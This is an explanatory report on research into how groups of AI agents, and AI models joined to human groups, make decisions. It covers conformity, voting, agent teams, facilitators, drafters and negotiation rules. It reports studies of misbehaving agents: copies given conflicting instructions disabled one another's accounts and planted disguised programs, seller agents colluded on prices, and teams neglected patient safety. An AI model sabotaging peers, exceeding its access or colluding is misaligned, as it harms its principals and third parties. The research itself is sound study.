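The size of a majority sometimes sways a model's answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent answer questions after reading the opinions of five others, some of them secretly instructed to argue for a wrong answer. One or two misleading opinions did little harm to most models' accuracy, but with three it fell sharply. When all five peers were wrong, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B fell below 10%. The deciding agents often did worse than they had alone, so they were giving up answers they could work out for themselves. An agent has some reason to defer to three peers who agree when it isn't sure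 of the answer.

Ko and colleagues also varied how the peers argued. Misleading peers did more damage when they ran on a more capable model, presumably because their arguments were better. When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, accuracy fell on most tasks, by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 14B on questions whose text contained the answer. Appeals to the speaker's own experience and expertise swayed Qwen2.5 14B on general knowledge questions, as did arguments laid out as formal logic, but neither had much effect on the smaller Qwen2.5 7B. These models are old and mostly small, so the effect sizes are out of date, but limiting message length is an easy precaution.

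A group label can affect whether a model adopts its peers' answer, even when the label has no bearing on whether that answer is right. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers. Without labels, the models switched to the peers' answer in 13.3% of trials. When told they belonged to "Group Blue", they switched in 16.4% of trials if the peers were also in Group Blue and in 4.2% if the peers were in Group Green. Real differences, such as which company had made the models, had similar but mostly weaker effects.

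A single dissenter may not stop a language model from conforming to a wrong majority. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people conformed far less when even one other person gave the right answer. Soffer and colleagues gave models such an ally and found no comparable benefit. Conformity rose to 21.4% when the wrong majority shared the model's label and the ally had the other label. In a group with models from several suppliers, the software should therefore remove model names and team labels from messages before passing them on.

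Agents also give way to avoid conflict. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked models a question with no right answer, whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. Each model had a stated preference and was told that several others preferred the opposite. Four of six models sided with the others more often when the ballot showed their names than when it was anonymous. This rose to five of six when the prompt added that the votes would count in a later performance evaluation. Showing names gives a model no new information about which fruit to choose, so social pressure is the likeliest explanation. The same tendency could lead a model to drop an objection to a contract.

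#### When discussion is better than a vote

Mansuri and colleagues tried to explain why discussion improves some groups and ruins others. Their model of a discussion starts with a wrong majority and a few agents who are right. An agent that disagrees with the majority either says so or withholds its dissent and repeats the majority's answer. If it repeats that answer, it may also come to give it in private. If it speaks up, everyone sees some disagreement and may reconsider. The group can recover only if agents withhold dissent less often than a critical rate:

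critical rate = γ ÷ (γ + a)

Here *a* is the share of agents who adopt the majority's answer in private after repeating it in public. The net rate of correction, γ, is how much more often disagreement moves agents towards the right answer than away from it. If γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the group can recover as long as agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. If *a* rises to 0.9, this critical rate falls to 40%.

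To measure these rates in nine real models, the researchers asked each agent for its answer twice, once for the group and once in a separate query, where they told it nobody else would see the answer. The further a group was above its own critical rate, the less it gained from discussion. This pattern held on HiddenBench, on the researchers' own hidden-profile tasks and on medical cases, but was unclear on a fourth set of questions. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion.

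Making agents state their private answers helps only when those answers differ from what they say publicly. When researchers required this, discussion improved for GPT-4o mini but not for three other models, whose public and private answers already matched. The bigger problem with reasoning models was that they adopted the majority's answer privately as well. Switching reasoning off made them more open to correction, and their groups gained more from discussion.

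Soffer and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Asking models to reason step by step halved conformity, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group labels. The results probably differ because the questions did. Soffer and colleagues' models had all the information they needed to work out the answer alone, so reasoning helped them resist other agents' wrong answers. In a hidden profile, an agent's own facts favor the wrong answer, so reasoning carefully about them produces a well-argued mistake. Step-by-step reasoning is therefore a sensible default when every agent has the same complete information, but it can't replace an exchange of facts when agents have different information.

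Appointing a devil's advocate is a popular remedy with very uneven results. When Li and colleagues told one agent in four to dissent, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but accuracy fell from 88.9% to 30.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had already been sharing facts well. Encouraging agents to believe whoever disagrees is also risky. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to 62% with the Sonnet models and stayed near 85% with Mythos 5. A general instruction to trust others more would help a lone liar as much as a lone truthful witness, so checking the disputed fact is better.

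### How much a majority is worth

Five independent agents that are each right 70% of the time, like the voters in the opening section, reach a correct majority with a probability of

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 83.7%

Now suppose that the five agents share one answer in half of all cases and vote independently in the other half. When they share an answer, the group is only as accurate as one agent. Its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 83.7%, or 76.8%, which halves the gain from voting. Adding voters helps only in the independent cases. Even with a thousand voters, the group would be right in 70% of the shared cases and almost all of the others, or about 85% overall.

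Real models' errors overlap more than this. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve items such as factual claims, maths solutions and computer programs. When they ran one model several times, the typical correlation between its errors was 1.00, the highest possible, and a majority of three runs was hardly better than a single run. For open-weight models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6.

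Li and Hai also give a formula for the error rate that remains however many equally accurate models vote:

remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

In this formula, p is one model's accuracy, ρ is the correlation, and Φ converts a score on the bell curve into a probability. With p at 0.7 and ρ at 0.6, the remaining error is about 25%, so an unlimited number of such models would be right about 75% of the time, only five percentage points better than a single model.

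Anthropic saw similar uniformity outside voting. When 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their copy of the code the same name. In a repeated game that rewards cooperation, the agents all chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. Agents selling identical goods agreed on minimum prices within three rounds if they had a private channel. Without one, they used a public listings board to match prices to the penny. A buyer who gets similar quotes from three sellers' agents should therefore be wary of treating them as proof of a competitive market, especially if the agents run on the same model.

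Choosing models from different companies helps, but less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about what a short text implies, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391 on the main set of questions. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

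A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model taking part. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports this for a vote among 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The table lists this result alongside Kohli's three sets of questions.

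| Questions | Models voting | Majority right | Best single model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two explanations is likelier | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Voting can still help before anyone has marked the answers, because until then nobody knows which model is best. On the first set of questions, the nine models averaged 67.5% individually, so the majority vote beat what a model picked at random would score on average. A firm with a few hundred past decisions with known outcomes can use them to find its best model, but a firm without any may still gain something from a mixed panel.

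Whoever sets up the vote also has to decide how many votes are enough. Suppose five independent agents screen supplier offers, and each approves 70% of good offers and 30% of bad ones. If approval takes three votes, the group accepts 16% of bad offers and rejects 16% of good ones. If it takes four, the group accepts 3% of bad offers but rejects 47% of good ones. The stricter rule makes sense when a bad contract costs far more than a missed good one. In Li and Hai's tests on questions they had set aside, choosing the number of votes based on the loss from each type of error reduced losses by 13% compared with a simple majority. Taking the correlations into account as well raised this to 16%. Most of the benefit therefore came from considering the losses, which requires no statistics on correlation.

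### Giving one agent responsibility for the result

A group can share its facts, vote sensibly and still produce something harmful because each member attended only to its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one acting as manager and eight as programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the result showed which goal the agents had put first.

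Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents detected a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to balance attracting readers against limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

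Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program on patient data, notice the cases it missed and try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. This evidence is weakened because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. Although it had to quote evidence for every label, it may have labelled neglect more readily in the bad runs. The link was also much less clear in the recommender task.

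A group chat helped with some models but not others, and neither peer review nor safety-focused review reliably closed the gap. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety wasn't enough. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the work, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15 points, apparently by making everyone more cautious. Combining the two raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy in both tasks, although Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind a single agent on the recommender.

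These results all come from Claude models. Catching more sepsis cases also meant spending more on treatment. For an agent team that buys supplies, the equivalent would be a lead that can block a well-priced purchase because of a safety recall. When Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, a task closer to office work, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics scores above a single agent's.

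Agents with conflicting instructions need someone in charge even more. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. The agents soon took one another for saboteurs, disabled one another's accounts and planted disguised programs. Almost all runs with Mythos 5 eventually ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. A person can quickly prevent this by comparing the agents' instructions before the work starts.

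#### A chair's personality can decide the case

Putting one agent in charge creates a different risk, because the decision then depends on how that agent behaves. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) simulated a hospital department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases of a spinal disease and a chair made the decision. Every run used identically worded medical evidence, and only the instructions about how the chair and its deputy should behave changed.

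| Chair's instructions | Decided to operate now | All three runs of a case agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No personality | 57% | 50% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% |

Surgery remained the plan in at least 88% of decisions under every chair, so the chair's personality mostly determined whether patients had the operation at once or had more tests first. Even when the prompt described only the chair's character, without explicit orders to be hasty or cautious, the decision was still to operate at once in 77.5% of runs under the autocratic chair and 15% under the avoidant one. The chairs can't all have been right, but Bai and colleagues didn't grade the decisions, so the study can't show which one was.

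The last column of the table shows why agreement across three runs doesn't establish that a system is reliable. The autocratic and avoidant chairs' decisions matched across runs much more often, but these chairs gave nearly every patient the same answer. Three decisions drawn at random from all those a chair made would have matched 81% of the time for the autocratic chair and 86% for the avoidant one.

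In one case, an elderly man with trouble walking had a narrowed spinal canal and signs of excess fluid in the brain. The chair without a personality reached a different conclusion in each of its three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real doctors had also performed that operation, but his walking kept getting worse, and they later treated the fluid.

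How a chair receives a warning seems to matter. The software gave the chair a list of the most important warning signs to answer, and even the autocratic chair acted on 76% of them, compared with 96% for the chair without a personality. That difference is based on nine cases and could be due to chance. Across all warning signs, including minor ones that appeared only in the transcript, the autocratic chair left 22 percentage points more unaddressed than the chair without a personality. The listed signs were also more serious, which may explain part of the contrast, but giving the chair a list is easy.

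### A procedure, and when to skip it

If one model can have all the facts, it should usually decide alone. Single agents with complete information beat ordinary group discussion by 50 points on HiddenBench, though by only about 15 with Anthropic's best model. A group makes more sense when the facts are held by different owners who won't release complete files, or when the material is too long for one model to handle well.

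Groups can also help when the work divides into separate parts. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately, but it also generated four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the code that both methods covered, the cost per flaw was similar. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so running both methods found more than either alone.

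The following sequence combines the remedies with the best evidence for decisions that do need a group. None of these studies tested the sequence as a whole.

| Step | What the software does | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Private answers | Asks each agent for an answer before it sees any other | Useful for measuring conformity; not tested as a remedy |
| 2. List of facts | Collects every relevant fact from each agent and marks those that only one agent has | Full disclosure gave 93–98% accuracy on 18 tasks; the marking is untested |
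| 3. Discussion | Calls on the quietest agent, asks for honest dissent, removes names and labels | Calling on quiet agents and asking for honesty are tested; removing labels follows from Soffer and colleagues' results |
| 4. Private vote | Keeps ballots anonymous and applies a threshold set in advance | Anonymity tested only on a question of taste; thresholds tested on four kinds of screening |
| 5. Safety lead | Gives one agent a written specification and authority to stop or change the result | Tested on Claude teams writing software and proposals, not on negotiation |

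Suppose four agents replace the managers choosing between Reed and Lane, the job candidates from the opening section. In the first step, all four privately choose Reed, as the managers would have. In the second step, the software finds four facts that only one agent has, all in Lane's favour, and puts them at the top of the list. The discussion then starts with the phone call to the former employer and the work sample instead of the file all the agents share. An agent that has already picked Reed may leave out facts about Lane, so the software should ask for every relevant fact, whichever candidate it favours.

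The private vote also reveals disagreement that agents hid during the discussion. If three agents publicly back Reed at the end but two of them vote for Lane, the group should reopen the discussion. The safety lead then checks for problems that no single member was watching for, such as the group relying on a reference that Lane never agreed to. For a purchase, the group still needs the acceptance check, because the lead is also a model and can make the same mistakes as the others.

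A developer can test whether the procedure is worth using on 50 past decisions with known outcomes. The same model decides each case twice, once alone with all the facts and once as a group of several agents that each hold some of the facts and follow the five steps. If the group is less accurate and the facts can all go into one file, the single model is the better choice.

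## Adding a model to a group of people

Software can force a group of agents to list every fact before they discuss anything, but it can't force people to. A manager may forget the phone call to Lane's former employer, think it unimportant, or keep quiet because three colleagues already prefer Reed. A company that wants people to make the decision can still add a model to their meeting as a facilitator, a critic or a drafter.

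| Job | What the model reads | What it writes | What it may improve | How it may tilt the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | The discussion, but not the members' files | Summaries, and questions to quiet members | More facts come out | A summary can drop a fact or make the current favourite look settled |
| Assigned critic | The discussion and the view it has to oppose | Objections and questions | The group tests a view before accepting it | Only the chosen target comes under attack, even if it is right |
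| Drafter | Each member's written opinion | A statement for the group to approve | People find wording they can all accept | Its wording decides which reasons survive |

### Facilitators and the facts that groups don't use

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested facilitation with 1,475 people in 281 groups. They preregistered the experiment, recording their main prediction and sample size in advance. Each group of five had ten minutes of online chat to choose one of three invented cities for a sporting event. At one point for each advantage and minus one for each drawback, Eldoron scored 6 and Myloria 2 on the full set of 30 facts. But each member's own facts put Myloria ahead, just as all four managers start out preferring Reed.

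Seventy groups had no help, 71 saw a single message urging them to share what they knew, 70 had an extra participant as facilitator, and 70 had OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator. The model posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Neither kind of facilitator had any information about the cities.

| Share of groups | No help | One message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
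| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned put Eldoron ahead | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without help and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. But they did not make better decisions. Given the number of groups, GPT-4o could plausibly lower the share of correct decisions by up to 23 percentage points or raise it by up to 6, compared with no help.

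Alsobay and colleagues conclude that the model made facts available but didn't change how people used them. Another likely reason is that many of the extra facts weren't the ones that mattered, since they hardly raised the share of groups whose discussion favoured Eldoron (second row of the table). Groups also gave facts about Myloria, their early favourite, almost twice the weight of facts about Eldoron.

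GPT-4o got more people to contribute partly by calling on them. It addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, while the human facilitators, who were untrained participants, did so in 25% of theirs. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators. People rated the model better at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting, and one person felt singled out.

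In a newer experiment, a model did improve decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose between candidates for a university post. A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had a model that messaged each member privately, and a third had one that wrote to the whole group. After each message from a participant, the model, OpenAI's GPT-5, rated from 0 to 100 how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for another candidate. It acted only if the highest rating was above 70. Like GPT-4o in the earlier experiment, it had no information about the options.

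All three members picked the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) without a facilitator and in 26 of 46 (56.5%) with each kind of facilitator. The gain for the two kinds combined was 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 7 to 41. Facilitation had a smaller effect on how much information members shared. Groups mentioned an average of 1.7 privately held facts about the right candidate without a facilitator, 1.9 with private messages and 2.3 with group messages. Only group messages produced a significant increase over having no facilitator, so better sharing can't fully explain why both kinds of facilitation did equally well.

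Part of the gain may come from groups agreeing more often. A decision counted as correct, and earned members a bonus, only if it was unanimous. The odds of a unanimous vote, right or wrong, were about four times as high with private facilitation as without. If half of the unaided groups were unanimous, then about 80% of the privately facilitated groups were, and unanimous groups were right 65% of the time without the model and 70% with it. In that case, the model mostly helped groups to agree, and a group that decides by majority would gain less. Córdova and colleagues excluded 48 of 186 groups under rules they had set in advance, mostly because someone never voted.

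The newer facilitator chose when to intervene, which may have helped, but the task was also easier. Each member's facts favored a different candidate, so no group began with everyone preferring the same wrong one. Participants also knew the rule was to choose the candidate with the most attributes rated "exceptional", whereas the city groups had to decide for themselves how much a friendly population or humid weather should count.

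The four managers resemble the city groups more closely, so a facilitator may prompt someone to mention the phone call without changing the vote. The managers could agree on how to weigh references, work samples and experience before discussing either candidate, then score both on the full list of facts. Neither experiment tested this, but it addresses the stage where the city groups failed. If the managers use a facilitator, it should probably message the whole group. Participants rated the shared version higher on seven of eight questions about their experience, and some disliked that the private version told each member something different.

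### What a critic improves and what it costs

A devil's advocate argues against a view whether or not it is wrong. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an LLM in this role could help groups follow an AI's advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. In 120 groups, 350 people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They first answered alone, then saw a prediction from a program called RiskComp, discussed the case and voted.

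Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences were deliberately left out of RiskComp's training data to create a blind spot. In the experiment, RiskComp was right in only 37.5% of cases involving such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. Some groups had no critic, and the rest had one of four critics built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each critic opposed either RiskComp or the group's initial majority, and either asked three questions at the start or argued throughout.

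Only one critic, which argued against RiskComp throughout, significantly raised accuracy, by at most about seven percentage points. A gain this large would appear by chance in 4.7% of experiments, or 19% after a correction for testing four critics. The gain also came mostly from cases like those in RiskComp's training data. No critic significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice, so the experiment is weak evidence that a critic helps a group learn when to distrust an AI.

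Groups with this critic also wrote about 198 more words, although they didn't report significantly more mental demand, time pressure or effort. They rated their own performance lower than any other groups did, despite being the most accurate. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a critic. Some of the irritation was avoidable, since it came from the model's repetitive messages and repeated questions about facts that nobody had.

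RiskComp's predictions were correct in about 56% of cases, so a critic aimed at RiskComp was attacking a correct prediction more than half the time. That is a reason to have the critic ask for evidence instead of recommending the opposite answer, and to let it stop once the group has answered.

#### When one member has less power

In many real groups, the person with the missing fact is also the most junior. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions favoured a safe choice, while the junior had reasons to prefer a bolder one. The seniors could also award the junior a bonus. Each group made one decision without AI and one with it.

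In half the groups, GPT-4o raised its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also privately send GPT-4o an objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments plus relayed objections |
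|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay was meant to protect juniors, but it stripped their objections of the authority of a human speaker. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior whose objection the group dismissed could not defend it without revealing whose it was. Only about a dozen juniors tried each version, so the exact ratings are uncertain, but the relay did worse on all three measures.

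About 80% of the groups' decisions followed the seniors' preference. The tasks had no right answer, so this doesn't show that the decisions were bad. But juniors who liked having the critic may still have had little influence. In an earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior questioned whether a critic was worth the energy if the outcome stayed the same.

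A company that wants to hear from junior staff should therefore be careful with hidden relays. A critic that openly questions everyone seems safer. For a fact such as the reference from Lane's former employer, the group will give more weight to a document it can check than to a message reworded by a model.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a common statement

The best-known drafter is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people deliberating rationally under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works with groups of about five people, who never talk to one another directly:

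1. Each member privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. One language model writes many candidate statements for the group, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging by that member's paragraph.
4. The software holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and shows the group the leading candidates.
5. The members rank those candidates themselves, and the winner goes back to them for written criticism.
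6. The system writes and selects revised statements using the criticism, and the members vote again.
7. Each member chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. The election compares the drafts in pairs. Suppose five colleagues are deciding how many days to spend in the office, and the drafts propose three fixed days (A), one fixed day (B) or none (C). The model predicts that two members would rank them A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and the fifth would rank them B, A, C. Draft B is only one person's first choice, but it wins because it beats both A and C by three votes to two.

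If the model wrongly predicts that the fifth member ranks the drafts A, B, C, draft A beats each of the others by three to two, so this one error changes the winner of the simulated election. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, acknowledge that the model may make such errors more often with people who express themselves less clearly or don't write in standard English. They suggest showing members their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. Unfairness can also arise earlier, if none of the drafts reflects a member's view, or later, through the rule for combining the rankings.

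### Whether people agree with the substance or the wording

In the 2024 experiments, people preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a bonus for winning, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional. The comparison also left out the stage in which group members criticise a draft.

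Smooth wording could explain much of that preference. Outside readers rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, though members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

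Other results are harder to explain by fluent wording alone. Members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. In a further experiment with 245 people, revisions that used the members' criticisms ranked above statements the same system wrote without using them.

Group members also came to agree more on the issues themselves. An index of agreement, which is 0 for an even split and 100 for unanimity, rose by about 8 points. It didn't change in separate groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. The shift was similar in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so it doesn't require the machine's style. But greater agreement doesn't show that a group's new opinion is better than its old one.

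#### What happens to the minority

To test whether the machine drowned out minorities, the researchers used software to place every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority:

statement's position = w × minority's average position + (1 − w) × majority's average position

Minorities made up 29% of members on average. The weight w was 0.29 for the first statements, equal to that share, and 0.36 for the revised ones. If the majority's average position is +1 and the minority's is −1, revision moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, slightly closer to the minority.

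This is good evidence against the claim that the machine just writes down what the majority thinks. But the measure covers only a statement's overall position, not its reasons. "We support three office days, with some reservations" could have the same position as "We support three office days, except for parents who collect children from school", but only the second preserves the objection in a form anyone can act on.

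People also moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority didn't shift further in that direction, so repetition alone is unlikely to have caused the shift. The minority may have heard good arguments, or some of its members may have given in.

Tessler and colleagues replicated the main results in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Agreement rose again, and groups moved in the same direction on five of nine issues. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The sample was more representative than before, but the system, research team and country were the same.

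Large groups may be harder to represent fairly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several ordinary language models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented people less well if they considered themselves in the minority. These models lacked the Habermas Machine's election and round of criticism, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier one. But a firm can't expect the same fairness from a chatbot that is only prompted to write a consensus.

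Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that seeking approval from a very large group could produce short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, then combining the tables' statements in stages. Members could check each stage, but a view held by a tenth of the people would have about one supporter per table. If the tables' statements left that view out, the later stages would have nothing to restore it from.

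A model's instructions also affect how much influence a minority has. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a drafter prompted to summarise everyone's opinions while "respecting the decision of the majority". A minority's argument can appear in such a statement without affecting its conclusion. That may be right after a binding vote, but it is wrong for a group still looking for a compromise.

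Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never made consensus the purpose of discussion. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. High approval ratings don't answer either objection, because people may approve of a text and still learn little about one another. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can record a disagreement, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the same system could be prompted to highlight where people differ. For five colleagues who have to work together afterwards, a list of unresolved points may be more useful than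 a paragraph they can all barely accept.

### Checks a group can run

Before the model writes anything, each member should privately record a choice, the main reasons for it and what would change their mind. This keeps the model's answer from influencing their initial choices, just as an individual expert should form a judgement before seeing an agent's. The group can also compare the recorded choices with the final vote. Members should exchange facts before revealing their choices.

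*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research finding that the order in which a model reads people's opinions can affect what it drafts. A group of five can test for this by running the model five times, with a different member's opinion first each time. The group should also run one of those orders five times, because a model's drafts vary even when the input stays the same. If the recommendation changes more across the different orders than across the repeats of one order, the order is influencing it, and the group should discuss the competing drafts instead of picking the most polished.

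A small group does not need predicted rankings, because five people can rank four drafts in a few minutes. It also should not use agents playing its members to forecast whether they will agree. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave agents the initial answers of real people in 100 groups and had them discuss the same logic puzzle. In the comparisons that best matched how people and agents took part, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, and their consensus did not indicate whether their answers were correct.

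The most useful check on a draft is to compare it with what each member wrote. For each of their reasons, members mark the sentence that contains it, or write "missing" if there isn't one. Suppose the three colleagues who want fixed office days gave eight reasons and the two who don't gave four. A draft that keeps seven of the eight and two of the four includes 75% of all the reasons but only half of the minority's. The two in the minority can then say which omissions they accept. If one of the missing reasons is that a colleague has to collect a child at three o'clock, the draft needs another revision before anyone votes on it.

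## Bargaining rules that catch or prevent bad deals

An agent that accepts a bad price may commit its principal at once, whereas colleagues can send back a poor draft before it takes effect. Better instructions, market prices and second opinions are all meant to improve the model's decisions. Ordinary software can also enforce rules about how the negotiation runs, which still hold when the model decides badly.

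### Separating binding offers from talk

Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent writes, "$75 might work if it's in good shape." The seller could take this as an offer, a hint or small talk. Software that extracts prices from such sentences will sometimes misread them.

Bergemann and colleagues avoid this by giving agents separate commands for making an offer at a stated price, accepting or rejecting the other side's offer, and sending a message. Agents can also look up past prices or end the talks. They can still persuade and bluff in messages, but only a formal offer followed by a formal acceptance creates a sale.

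A binding offer should state every term. In the car sales that Cosentino and colleagues studied, when an agent left a term out of an offer, the software reused its value from an earlier offer, so an agent could accept a warranty or delivery date that nobody had mentioned for several turns.

Formal commands also make losing deals easy to count. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, each of five models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. For 200 of them, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so the agents should have walked away. The first two columns of figures cover the other 400, with failed talks counted as zero.

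| Model | Surplus won as buyer | Surplus won as seller | Losing sales when no deal was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46% | 74% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 67% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 46% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 55% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% | 55% | 1.9% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining room per round, the fastest of the five sellers. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it closed the fewest deals and took the smallest share of the surplus. Sellers did better than buyers in nearly every pairing. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the rule that the seller names the first price, but when DeepSeek-V3 bargained against itself under the same rule, the two sides split the surplus almost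 evenly.

GPT-4.1 made 23 losing sales in 1,000 attempts, all to o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 19, also all to o3. A firm that had tested either model only against the other four opponents would have found no losing sales. The prompts forbade such deals and told agents to calculate their gain before answering, and the commands recorded the losing sales but did not prevent them.

#### What training changed

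Bergemann and colleagues also used the commands to train two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. They were then trained by reinforcement learning, negotiating against GPT-4.1 and receiving rewards for good results.

Imitation training taught the models to hold out for better terms, sometimes for too long. Against GPT-4.1, the larger model's agreement rate as a seller fell from 97% to 49%. When the imitation-trained sellers reached a deal, they took between 51% and 68% of the surplus, depending on the item's price. Even at 68%, the larger model would have won only about 34% of the surplus overall, compared with 38% before training. Reinforcement learning raised its agreement rate to 99%, but its share in completed deals fell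 back to 40%, almost the same as before imitation training.

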